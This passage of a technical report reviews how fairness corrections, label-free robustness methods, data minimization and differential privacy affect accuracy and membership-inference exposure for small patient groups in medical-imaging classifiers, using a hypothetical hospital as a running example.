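The smallest subgroups remained the most exposed under every correction and attack. This may be partly an artifact, because two of the attacks choose their cutoffs using the correct answers, which inflates results for small groups. But it is consistent with the other evidence in this report that rare cases are easier to detect. No correction reduced leakage for every model and dataset, and none reliably improved accuracy for underrepresented groups.

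The evidence on reweighting is mixed. In their 2025 experiments, Tian and colleagues found that it lowered the average success of the standard attack, as the other corrections did. But da Silva, Batista-Jr and colleagues, in *Data-level sampling for dealing with imbalanced datasets*, found that reweighting leaked more than discarding records. They trained networks to predict people's incomes and scientists' future productivity, where the common answer was four to five times as frequent as the rare one. They trained some networks with errors on the rare answer weighted 4.5 times as heavily, and others on a balanced sample that left out most records with the common answer. The attacker's advantage averaged up to 0.3 with reweighting and was lower with the balanced sample. This study balanced answers rather than demographic groups, and the attacker saw only whether each prediction was right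 or wrong.

### Combining corrections with differential privacy

Suleymanov and colleagues also trained random forests and neural networks with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model. For random forests, this brought the likelihood-ratio attack to within 2 points of guessing in nearly every subgroup, with or without a fairness correction. The table shows how differential privacy changed the accuracy of forests without a correction, in percentage points. "Privileged" and "unprivileged" are the audit's terms for the groups that usually get better and worse treatment, respectively.

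| Dataset | Unprivileged, unfavorable outcome | Privileged, unfavorable outcome | Unprivileged, favorable outcome | Privileged, favorable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing (age) | +4.1 | +1.6 | −39.7 | −35.0 |
| Criminal defendants (race) | +12.8 | +13.9 | −29.9 | −36.7 |
| Medical care (race) | +2.3 | +5.2 | −25.4 | −33.1 |
| Artificial data | −25.5 | −0.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |

In Suleymanov and colleagues' results on the real datasets, accuracy losses followed the outcome more than race or age. They call the subgroups with drastic losses "privileged", but by their notation these are the people with favorable outcomes in both groups. The forests probably became more likely to predict the unfavorable outcome for everyone, which would raise accuracy for people who had that outcome and lower it for the rest. In Chang and Shokri's version of the bank data, 87% of customers had the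 unfavorable outcome, which would make it an easy default for a noisy model. On the artificial data, where the favorable outcome is more common, the loss fell on the tiny subgroup of minority members with the unfavorable outcome.

Combining a fairness correction with differential privacy sometimes made accuracy worse. On data about criminal defendants, differential privacy lowered the accuracy of forests trained with the equal-error constraint by 54 points, to below 5%, for unprivileged people with the favorable outcome. Reweighting generally preserved accuracy better, at least for people with unfavorable outcomes. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that differential privacy often narrowed the gap between groups only because accuracy fell overall.

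Weaker privacy guarantees didn't solve the problem. On the same data, one of the attacks stayed within 2 points of guessing for white defendants with the favorable outcome in only one of five setups with an epsilon of 3, and in none with an epsilon of 5. Model accuracy for these defendants still dropped by up to 49 points, so they lost both privacy and accuracy.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when similar experiments are compared. Two studies, one by Chang and Shokri and the other by Suleymanov and colleagues, applied the same constraint method to decision trees with a maximum depth of 10, partly on the same datasets, and both found that it could increase leakage. The 2026 audit's reductions in leakage came from random forests, and those in Tian and colleagues' work came from averages over whole datasets.

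A constraint can cause memorization only if the model has enough capacity to memorize. Chang and Shokri varied the depth of their trees on the law school data. For the worst-served subgroup, the constraint raised the attack's accuracy from 56.1% to 58.3% in trees with up to 5 levels of questions, from 71.1% to 81.8% with 10 levels, and from 87.4% to 95.5% with 15. But capacity doesn't explain everything. In the 2026 audit, random forests generally leaked more than single trees, yet the constraint reduced the forests' leakage. Suleymanov and colleagues did not isolate the reason.

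Group size also matters. Chang and Shokri's smallest subgroup had about 25 training records, and its exposure under the constraint grew as they shrank it. In Tian and colleagues' main test, the minority supplied a tenth of the photographs, drawn from a collection of more than 200,000. Their networks probably had enough minority examples to learn general patterns instead of memorizing individual members.

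Results also depend on what the attacker knows. On Chang and Shokri's constrained networks, an attack with one cutoff for everyone was 60.8% accurate on the smallest subgroup. Using each person's group and label to set separate cutoffs raised this to 69.2%, although part of the increase comes from fitting a cutoff to so few records.

Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that fairness can prevent unequal exposure only against limited classes of attackers. Suppose the hospital's classifier has identical error rates for groups A and B, both on its training patients and on new ones. An attacker who learns only whether each diagnosis was right would identify training patients equally well in both groups. An attacker who also sees the classifier's confidence might still identify those in group B more easily, because equal error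 rates don't guarantee similar confidence scores. The hospital could release only "ill" or "healthy", but Tian and colleagues point out that doctors sometimes need the confidence level to choose a treatment.

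## Can a gap be closed with fewer records or without knowing who belongs to the group?

Fairness corrections usually start from a full set of records and a group label for every patient. The invented hospital may lack those labels and may want to keep fewer records. Several methods need less of this data, but most reduce one kind of sensitive data and leave the others unchanged or increase them.

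### Group labels only for checking

The least demanding approach is to train the classifier in the ordinary way and use group labels only on a separate set of patients. The hospital trains several versions with different settings, measures each one's gap on the labeled patients, and releases the version with the smallest gap. This does not make the classifier retain more about its training patients.

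The labeled set has to include enough people from the small group, though. If the hospital sets aside a fifth of its 10,000 patients, about 40 will be from group B, and about 8 of those will be ill. A version that catches one more of the 8 scores 12.5 percentage points higher, so the best-scoring version may just be lucky. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several corrections on deliberately small and unbalanced image datasets and found that choosing a model and tuning its settings were both unreliable with so few minority examples set aside.

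A small gap at one hospital also doesn't guarantee a small gap at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 classifiers on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait, the classifiers with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

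### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a neural network combines the features that the earlier layers compute into a score. A network may have learned the signs of disease in group B while its last layer gives too much weight to cues that work only for group A. Deep feature reweighting, a method from 2022, tries to fix only that layer. The hospital would train a network on 8,000 patients and freeze everything but the last layer. It would then pick equal numbers of ill and healthy people from each group among the other 2,000 patients and fit a new last layer to them. It would need group labels for 2,000 patients instead of 10,000.

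*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigates why this works, using two image and two text datasets. The researchers varied the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the main training data and for the data used to refit the last layer. Retraining clearly raised worst-group accuracy only when the refitting data was better balanced than the main training data. On two of the datasets, a retrained network did about as well as one trained from the start on data with the same balance as the refitting data (the correlation was above 0.9). The benefit comes from the balance of the data, which the hospital can control with a small labeled set.

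That set may be very small. With 8 ill patients from group B, a balanced set contains only 32 people, and a last layer with hundreds or thousands of parameters could easily memorize them. Last-layer retraining hardly changed how many members an attack could identify in Zhang, Pang and Mauw's tests on celebrity photographs, but those datasets were much larger.

Retraining only the last layer also can't add features the network never learned. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) applied group-robust training to the last layer alone. Worst-group accuracy on two image tasks was 65% and 76%, compared with published results of 91% and 89% for networks that used group labels throughout training. These results aren't directly comparable, because the features came from a deliberately simple training setup and the test data differed.

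### Finding badly served patients without labels

Group-robust training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the largest group error, max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average error in group g. As Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, points out, the method requires a group label for every training example and can overfit small groups. Labeling everyone doesn't eliminate the gap either. In a comparison in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), group-robust training on chest X-rays had a worst-group accuracy of 74.5% and an average accuracy of 78.9%.

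*Just Train Twice* (2021) uses a model's mistakes in place of group labels. The developer trains a first model, limiting it so that it doesn't memorize everything, and collects the training examples it still gets wrong. A second model trains on the same data with those examples counted more heavily. If the first model relies on a cue that misleads for group B, many of the examples it gets wrong will be group B patients. Training needs no group labels, but the developer still uses a small set with group labels to tune the settings.

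A later method, automatic feature reweighting, applies the same idea to the last layer. Apart from a correction for how common each answer is, it gives each patient a weight proportional to

exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the first model gave the correct diagnosis, and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, a patient whose correct diagnosis got a probability of 20% counts about 16 times as much as one whose diagnosis got 90%. Hill and colleagues argue that such weights help because they balance the groups indirectly. They therefore expect retraining on a set balanced with real group labels to be the upper limit for label-free versions.

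Balancing the data only by answer, so that it has equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, requires no group labels. This helps on the standard test datasets, where the smallest group is often concentrated in one answer, such as blond men among photographs of blond people. At the hospital, if the disease is equally common in both groups, group B would still make up only 2% of the balanced data.

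Another option is to search for groups in the model's features. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes an earlier method called GEORGE, which clusters the features of an ordinary model and applies group-robust training to the clusters as if they were groups. GEORGE also chooses the final model by accuracy on the worst cluster, so it uses no true group labels at any stage. But a cluster may not correspond to any group the hospital cares about.

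Delzer and Bender tested each label-dependent correction twice, once with true group labels and once with labels from an automatic tool that clusters maps of the image regions behind each decision. The tool worked poorly when the misleading cue was complex or the minority group was tiny, which is when a hospital would most need it. The most consistent method in their comparison needed no group labels. It adds altered copies of the training images to break the link between the misleading cue and the answer.

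Even accurate group labels may be for the wrong groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found on four datasets, including chest X-rays, that the results of group-robust training and resampling depended heavily on the choice of subgroups. If a classifier misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, drain labels may help more than sex labels, and they are less sensitive than labels for race or religion.

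Label-free methods may affect privacy differently. The patients the first model gets wrong include those with rare conditions or wrong labels, and models tend to memorize both. Giving these patients more weight could make them easier to detect. Neither Hill and colleagues nor Delzer and Bender measured leakage, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

### Guessing who belongs to the group

A hospital with group labels for a few hundred patients can train a model to predict the labels of the rest. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes a method that does this and then applies group-robust training to the predicted groups. *FairEnc* (2026) summarizes a newer variant that gives less weight to records whose predicted labels are more likely to be wrong. According to that summary, the variant made predictions notably fairer with little loss of accuracy.

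Errors in predicting group membership matter most when the group is small. Suppose the hospital's model predicts the right group for 95% of patients in each group. It will correctly label 190 of the 200 group B patients but also put 490 group A patients in group B, so only 28% of the 680 patients it labels as group B will belong there. If the diagnostic classifier is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B, and the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the measured gap will be about 2.8 points instead of 10. A correction aimed at the predicted group would mostly give extra weight to group A patients.

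This approach also produces sensitive data, because the hospital then has a guess about the race of every patient, including those who chose not to state it, and some of the guesses are wrong.

### Pre-trained models and synthetic patients

A hospital can also reduce its need for records by starting from a network already trained on other data, because the network then has less to learn from the hospital's own patients. Tobaben and colleagues' comparison also suggests that a network leaks less when only its last layer is trained on the sensitive data. However, the starting model can have its own faults, such as MedCLIP's reliance on chest drains, and may contain traces of the people in its original training data.

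Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, combined pre-training with synthetic X-rays. They trained a public image generator on about 68,000 X-rays from a Boston hospital, each paired with the findings from its report and the patient's age, sex and race. They then generated images from each report's prompt, rewritten for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Separate classifiers checked whether each image matched the requested age, sex and race, and the researchers discarded prompts whose images repeatedly failed, leaving 565,154 images.

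Classifiers pre-trained on the synthetic images and then trained on 66,000 real ones reached an AUC of 0.798 in Boston, compared with 0.772 for classifiers pre-trained on everyday photographs and trained on the same real images. Across five datasets, synthetic pre-training raised the AUC by an average of 6.5%. It also reduced the underdiagnosis gap, the difference between subgroups in how often the classifier misclassifies ill patients as healthy, by an average of 19.3%. With synthetic pre-training, a classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real images to match one trained on all 66,000.

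That saving doesn't reduce the total number of records, because the generator was already trained on the full set. It would mainly benefit another hospital, which could download the published images and add a smaller number of its own. Moroianu and colleagues did not test that case, because their real training images all came from Boston.

The method also worked least well for Asian patients, the group with the fewest real images. The researchers gave the generator 155,928 prompts for each racial or ethnic group. More than 99.8% of the prompts for White, Black and Hispanic patients produced an accepted image, but only 63% of those for Asian patients did. Moroianu and colleagues suggest this is likely because Asian patients supplied just 2,452 of the real images. The extra training improved the AUC in Boston for every combination of sex and race except Asian women, for whom the change was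 not significant. The gap in AUC between the best and worst combinations stayed at 0.149.

A generator can combine what it learned about Asian patients with what it learned about disease in everyone else. But Feldman's long-tail theory suggests that it can't show what a rare condition looks like if none of the 2,452 images contains it.

Synthetic data can also move the privacy problem from the classifier to the generator. Researchers have extracted training images from image generators. Moroianu and colleagues trained theirs for about 28 passes over its data, and repeated passes usually increase memorization. They call for more research on whether their approach could reveal patients' identities through memorized data. Their generator also needed a race label for every real image, so the method still requires group labels.

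The table shows what each method would require from the hospital.

| Method | Records | Group labels | Traces in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only for checking | The usual number, plus a test set | Test set only | No change |
| Last-layer retraining | The usual number, some held back for the last layer | Held-back set only | Little change in one test on photographs |
| Group-robust training | The usual number | Every training record | Little change in exposure in the same test |
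| Upweighting a first model's mistakes | The usual number | A small set for tuning | Possibly more for unusual or mislabeled patients |
| Clustering the model's features | The usual number | None | Unmeasured |
| Predicted group labels | The usual number | A small true set, plus a guess for everyone else | Depends on the correction |
| Pre-trained model | Fewer of the hospital's own | None, except for checking | Fewer from the hospital's patients, possibly some from the original data |
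| Synthetic patients | Fewer of the hospital's own, but many for the generator | Every record used to train the generator | Some may move to the generator |

### Models that recognize race

Most of these methods do not change a model's ability to work out a patient's race from an X-ray, which is another kind of sensitive information. Gichoya and colleagues could not find a single cause for this ability. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65, far below the image models. The image models still recognized Black patients with an AUC of about 0.95 after the researchers removed the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone appears.

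Degrading medical images didn't remove the information about a patient's race. A model could predict race better than chance from images of only 4 by 4 pixels, and in most cases one ninth of an X-ray was nearly as informative as the whole. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that making medical imaging models "colorblind" may be impossible. They recommend that developers test their models for racial bias and include self-reported race in datasets so that others can do so too, because a model can use race even when the data has no race labels.

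Yang and colleagues tested whether reducing this ability makes models fairer. They froze each classifier's features and trained a simple model to predict patients' traits from them. Classifiers whose features predicted a trait more accurately tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases they highlight. Several corrections closed most of the gap in Boston with little loss in overall AUC. One was adversarial training, which penalizes the classifier when a second network can predict a patient's group from the classifier's features.

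The advantage did not reliably carry over to new hospitals, because a change of hospital affects some groups more than others. For example, a classifier trained on Stanford X-rays misclassified ill men and ill women as healthy at about the same rate. On Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues then compared ways of choosing a model without seeing data from the new hospital. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and trait, the models whose features contained the least demographic information had smaller gaps on average than the models with the smallest gap on the original data. Among the training methods, adversarial removal did best. But fairer models often had less accurate probabilities for some groups, so a predicted risk of 30% could correspond to different actual risks in different groups.

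In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), Parikh, Petersen and colleagues argue that removing all demographic information is the wrong goal. Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease. If a classifier's features contain no information about group membership, it must flag the same share of each group, and some of its answers must be wrong. In general,

e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|

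where e is a group's error rate and π is the share of its members who are ill. Here the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, even if the disease is easy to see. A less strict goal is to make the features look alike among ill patients from both groups, and separately among healthy ones. This allows the classifier to flag more people in the group with more disease, and it implies equal error rates.

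The researchers tested both goals on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They removed half of one group's positive cases to make the outcome less common in that group. On Dutch census data, strict removal lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 and widened the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. The less strict version had an AUC of 0.89 and a gap of 0.03.

On the X-ray tasks, however, even strict removal narrowed the gap, from 0.10 to 0.05 for fluid in the lungs and from 0.09 to 0.05 for an enlarged heart. The less strict version reduced these gaps further, to 0.02 and 0.01, and both versions lowered the AUC by only 0.01. The removal was incomplete, since a model could still predict the patient's sex from the features with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.64, down from 0.98. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because they, too, trimmed unnecessary demographic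 information without removing all of it.

This interpretation fits the results of Yang and colleagues, who found that less demographic information was better but did not show that having none would be best. Developers would do well to reduce the information that a diagnosis doesn't need and check the effect in each group. This requires group labels during training, and Askari and Golnari's results suggest it would do little to hide the patients in the training data.

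### Turning data minimization into a procedure

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, expressed the legal principle as an optimization problem. They start with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each fact, and decide for every cell whether to keep it. The goal is to

minimize ‖B‖₁ subject to J(θ_B) − J(θ) ≤ α

where ‖B‖₁ is the number of cells kept, J is the model's error on the original data, θ and θ_B are the parameters after training on the full and the reduced table, and α is the largest acceptable increase in error. The same fact can be necessary for one person and superfluous for another. Solving the problem exactly would take too much computation, so the researchers used approximate methods.

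On data about bank customers, keeping only 18.75% of the cells reduced accuracy by 2%, and keeping 6.25% reduced it by 5%. In five runs of the same method with different random choices, each keeping a quarter of the cells, no two runs had more than about 26% of their retained data in common. Many different subsets can therefore be sufficient, which complicates any legal test of which data are necessary.

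Discarding data protected people less than these figures suggest. Ganesh and colleagues simulated a breach in which an attacker steals the reduced table and tries to match each row to a known person. On images of handwritten digits, most of the data-reduction methods still let the attacker succeed almost every time when only about 20% of the data remained, because a few unusual facts are enough to identify someone. Deleting whole records reduced the risk more predictably. The risk also fell by more than half, at the same accuracy, when the choice of which facts to drop depended partly on how identifying they were. These tests covered only the stored data, and a trained model can leak in other ways.

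### Do small groups lose out first?

Ganesh and colleagues expect minimization to remove mostly data that resemble the majority, because those data are the most redundant. They also expect it to leave minorities more exposed. They did not test this and left fairness to future work. Other studies suggest the effect depends on the rule for choosing which data to drop.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) reports a test in which researchers dropped 20% of ImageNet's photographs, chosen by measures of how much each one contributes to training. Accuracy fell slightly more for the classes that were already hard. In *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022), researchers instead dropped records according to their effect on fairness. On US census data, they got the best balance of accuracy and fairness between men and women when they kept 20% to 40% of the records. When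 they kept less than 10%, the disparity rose sharply. Dropping records at random left the disparity high and lowered accuracy a lot.

Dropping the most exposed people from the training data has the opposite effect on a small group from dropping the most redundant ones. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a defense that filters out the training records most at risk of exposure, using handwritten digits whose colors were misleading for a minority. The defense removed minority records more often and reduced accuracy more for the minority, though milder filtering did less harm. Without the defense, a test record that the researchers planted in the training data was much more exposed if it belonged to the minority, with measured leakage corresponding to an epsilon of at least 1.145, compared with 0.043 for a majority record. Filtering out exposed records will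 therefore tend to remove more of the small group's records.

A model doesn't always need a small group's records to perform well on that group. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) trained face detectors after removing all the faces of one ethnic group. This usually made little difference, even to how well the detectors found that group's faces. The exception was Black faces, which the detectors already missed more often and detected even less well after the removal. Developers can only find out whether removing a group's records will hurt performance by testing each group separately.

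The invented hospital could use this to decide which records to delete. If accuracy for group A barely improves beyond 2,000 patients, it could delete 7,800 patients from group A and keep all 200 from group B. Group B would then make up 9% of the data instead of 2%. But if the square-root law in Tobaben and colleagues' experiments holds for group A, an attacker's advantage against each of the remaining 2,000 would rise about 2.2-fold, while the expected number of group A patients identified beyond chance would fall by the same factor. Group B patients could also become easier to detect, because fewer group A records would help determine the parameters the two groups share.

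## Does differential privacy protect small groups at the cost of their accuracy?

Unlike the methods discussed so far, differential privacy gives patients in the training data a guarantee, by limiting how much any one record can change the trained model. In early experiments, models trained this way lost much of their accuracy on small groups. Later work on large collections of chest X-rays avoided most of that loss, but cases that appear only once or twice in the data remain a problem.

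### The guarantee

A training algorithm M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training, and the inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped. Suppose S contains every classifier that calls a particular group B patient ill. If training without her record produces such a classifier 10% of the time, then at ε = 1 training with her record can do so at most 27% of the time, because e¹ is about 2.7. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 11%. The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for exceeding these limits. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat et al., 2025), a review of 74 studies, recommends a δ no larger than one divided by the number of records, which is 0.0001 for the invented hospital.

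The usual training method protects people better than the inequality alone guarantees. At ε = 8, a value many studies use, e^ε is about 3,000, so the inequality seems to allow almost anything. But Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* that an attacker who has narrowed the possibilities to 18 equally likely people can identify the one in the training data at most half the time. The guarantee also holds whatever else the attacker knows, unlike the protection of being in a large group.

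### Why private training costs a small group more

The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, changes how each training step uses the records. The program picks a random batch of records and calculates a gradient gᵢ for each one, which describes how the error on that record changes as each parameter changes. Ordinary training averages these gradients. Private training first shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, which is called clipping:

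g̃ᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every parameter, divides by the batch size, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Clipping caps what one record can contribute, and the noise hides whatever it did contribute. Berrada and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the result,

ε ≈ B√T / (σN)

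where B is the batch size, T is the number of steps and N is the number of records.

Suppose a typical batch of 500 at the hypothetical hospital has 490 patients from group A and 10 from group B. The classifier still makes large errors on group B, so those patients' gradients have a length of 10, compared with 2 for group A. Clipping with C = 1 halves each group A gradient and cuts each group B gradient to a tenth of its length. Measured by total gradient length, group A's influence on the update rises from about 10 times group B's to 49 times.

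Suppose each group's pull is spread evenly over a million parameters that matter only to that group, and σ = 1. Before dividing by batch size, one step moves each of group A's parameters by 0.49 (from 490 patients) and each of group B's by 0.01 (from 10 patients), while adding noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over many steps, the pulls add up and the noise partly cancels. After 400 steps, the pull on each parameter totals 196 for group A and 4 for group B, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 20. The classifier has therefore learned what it needs for group A, but the changes to group B's parameters are mostly noise.

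In this simplified case, the rule of thumb implies that

signal / noise ≈ ε × n_g / √p

where n_g is the number of records from the group and p is the number of parameters that matter to it. Here ε is about 1, which gives 200/1,000 = 0.2 for group B and 9.8 for group A. The ratio depends on how many records the group has and not on its share of the data, so deleting group A patients to balance the dataset wouldn't help group B at the same ε. Real gradients don't all point the same way, and group B benefits from group A's records wherever the two groups share parameters. But the formula identifies what could help: more records from the group, a weaker guarantee, or fewer parameters left to learn.

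Reweighting doesn't help much. If the hospital gives group B records a weight of 49 before clipping, clipping removes the extra weight. If it applies the weight after clipping, one record can change the sum by 49 times as much, so the same guarantee needs 49 times as much noise.

### The first measurements

The accuracy that privacy costs a group k is

π_k = acc(ordinary model, group k) − E[acc(private model, group k)]

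where E is an average over the randomness of private training. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) takes this definition from Esipova and colleagues. Privacy widens a gap when it costs the worse-served group more.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed that private training can reduce accuracy much more for a rare class than for a common one. They trained a small network on handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500 and leaving about 6,000 of each other digit. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 97% on 8s and 99% on 2s. Private training at ε = 6.23 lowered accuracy by 20 points on 8s, to 77%, but by only 1 point on 2s, to 98%.

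Clipping alone or noise alone left accuracy on 8s at 93%, but the two together lowered it. A batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s, and clipping reduced their large gradients to about the size of the noise. Their average gradient was still 110 after 60 passes through the data, compared with 11 for the common digits, so the network was far from having learned them. Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε.

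Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern with groups of people. Differential privacy reduced a gender classifier's accuracy more on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones, and darker-skinned faces made up 500 of its 30,000 training images. It also reduced a tweet sentiment model's accuracy more on African-American English, which made up 1,000 of 61,000 tweets. Group size was not the only factor. In a test on photographs of animals and plants, the private model still classified reptiles well, though they were relatively rare. In a test on age, the groups on which the ordinary model was least accurate tended to lose the most accuracy.

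### Better training and a better starting point

These results came from fairly small batches and, for the digits, a network trained from scratch. Four years later, Berrada and colleagues used much larger batches and a network without batch normalization (a common component that mixes information between records), tuned the noise carefully, and averaged the parameters over time. They also started from a network that had already learned from 14 million everyday photographs, so it had less to learn from the private data. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) had already reached 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 0.5 with larger models, more computation and more pre-training data.

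On a Stanford dataset of 224,000 chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.900 without differential privacy, 0.892 at ε = 8 and 0.863 at ε = 1. On a Boston dataset of 377,000, it was 0.811, 0.795 and 0.764. Berrada and colleagues also divided the Boston data into groups by combinations of age, sex and race, and measured how far each group's AUC was from the overall AUC, averaging over 20 runs. Private training at ε = 8 did not make these differences systematically larger. Results varied more in the smallest groups, but the average change was close to zero.

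AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so this comparison could miss a change in false alarms or missed diagnoses. Berrada and colleagues also caution that the result may hold only for groups above a minimum size. The invented hospital has about a fortieth of the Boston dataset's records.

For simple models, there is a mathematical limit on how much privacy can widen a gap. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, prove that, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors,

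|fairness of private model − fairness of ordinary model| ≤ K√p / (nε)

where n is the total number of records. The proof first shows that two models with similar parameters have similar accuracy in every group. It then shows that the noise moves the parameters a distance that shrinks as n grows. The constant K is smaller when the model is confident about a group, because a small change in the parameters then flips fewer predictions.

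Mangold and colleagues calculated how much differential privacy could change the difference between a group's accuracy and everyone's, using logistic regression at ε = 1. The limit was 9.75 percentage points with 182,339 records about celebrity photographs, and 0.26 points with about 1.5 million US census records. In the private models they trained, the difference changed by less than the limit but followed the same trend. For the invented hospital's 10,000 patients, the limit would be above 100 points, so it would rule nothing out. The proof also requires a model with a single best set of parameters, which excludes neural networks, and it compares the private model only with an ordinary one that may itself be unfair.

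### Accuracy by subgroup on chest X-rays

*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) tested several levels of privacy on 193,311 X-rays from a hospital in Aachen, Germany. The researchers first trained a network on 210,652 X-rays from Boston without privacy, then trained it privately on the Aachen images to detect eight findings. The table shows the average AUC on new patients.

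| ε | Everyone | Men | Women | Under 30 | 30–59 | 60–69 | 70–79 | 80 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.897 | 0.895 | 0.901 | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.882 |
| 7.89 | 0.874 | 0.871 | 0.877 | 0.897 | 0.890 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.855 |
| 4.71 | 0.869 | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.891 | 0.886 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.851 |
| 2.04 | 0.858 | 0.855 | 0.862 | 0.888 | 0.875 | 0.859 | 0.845 | 0.839 |
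| 1.06 | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.854 | 0.877 | 0.869 | 0.850 | 0.837 | 0.830 |
| 0.54 | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.860 | 0.840 | 0.827 | 0.822 |
| 0.29 | 0.831 | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.865 | 0.852 | 0.830 | 0.817 | 0.813 |

Patients under 30 were the smallest group, with only 4,279 of the 153,502 training images, but the model did best on them at every privacy level. At the strictest setting, they lost about 0.05 in AUC, while patients over 80 lost about 0.07. The difference between the two groups grew from about 0.03 to 0.05. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues think young patients' X-rays are easier to read because these patients cooperate better and have fewer other illnesses. Across the eight findings, the loss in AUC at ε = 7.89 also had almost no correlation with the number of examples (0.06). The findings that were hardest to detect without privacy tended to lose the most.

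The team's second dataset was much smaller, with 975 training scans. A pancreatic cancer classifier trained on it without pre-training had an AUC of 0.997 without differential privacy, 0.993 at ε = 8 and 0.868 at ε = 0.29. The difference between men and women grew from 0.010 to 0.026.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy more on other kinds of medical data than on chest X-rays. In the review by Mohammadi and colleagues, a classifier of skin images fell from 69.1% accuracy to 61.2% at ε = 10 and to 43% at ε = 3. A classifier that detected disorders from speech fell from 99.1% to 88.3% at ε = 0.9, and privacy harmed some age groups more than others. Only five of the 74 studies in the review examined fairness between groups, and almost none tried to correct for unequal losses.

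### When a gap shrinks because everyone does worse

In January 2026, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues published a larger comparison, *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, with 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They trained the same network from five starting points. Two were pretrained on everyday images, one with labels and one by self-supervision, which needs no labels. Two were pretrained on labeled Boston X-rays, one of them with differential privacy. The fifth was a set of random parameters.

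The table shows averages over the five datasets, with the strict setting at ε ≤ 1. The worst subgroup is the one with the lowest AUC among men, women and three age bands. The age gap is the difference between the best and worst age bands.

| Starting point | AUC without privacy | AUC at ε ≤ 1 | Worst subgroup at ε ≤ 1 | Age gap without privacy | Age gap at ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.498 | 0.048 | 0.036 |
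| Everyday photographs, labeled | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.613 | 0.066 | 0.062 |
| Web images, self-supervised | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.663 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.782 | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Chest X-rays, with privacy | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.061 | 0.072 |

Privacy narrowed the age gap to the smallest in the table when the network started from random parameters, but only because the classifier was guessing for everyone. The gap also narrowed slightly for the network pretrained on labeled photographs, but the AUC of its worst subgroup fell by 0.177. Suleymanov and colleagues' private models also narrowed gaps by losing accuracy overall. These models would look like improvements if judged by the gap alone, so Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues recommend also reporting the worst subgroup's AUC.

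Pretraining data mattered most on the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training X-rays, close to the invented hospital's 10,000. The AUC of a model pretrained on labeled photographs fell from 0.885 without privacy to 0.594 at the strict setting, while that of a model pretrained on chest X-rays fell only from 0.943 to 0.905. Training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network raised the AUC from 0.905 to 0.925, which fits the idea that noise does less harm when there are fewer parameters to learn.

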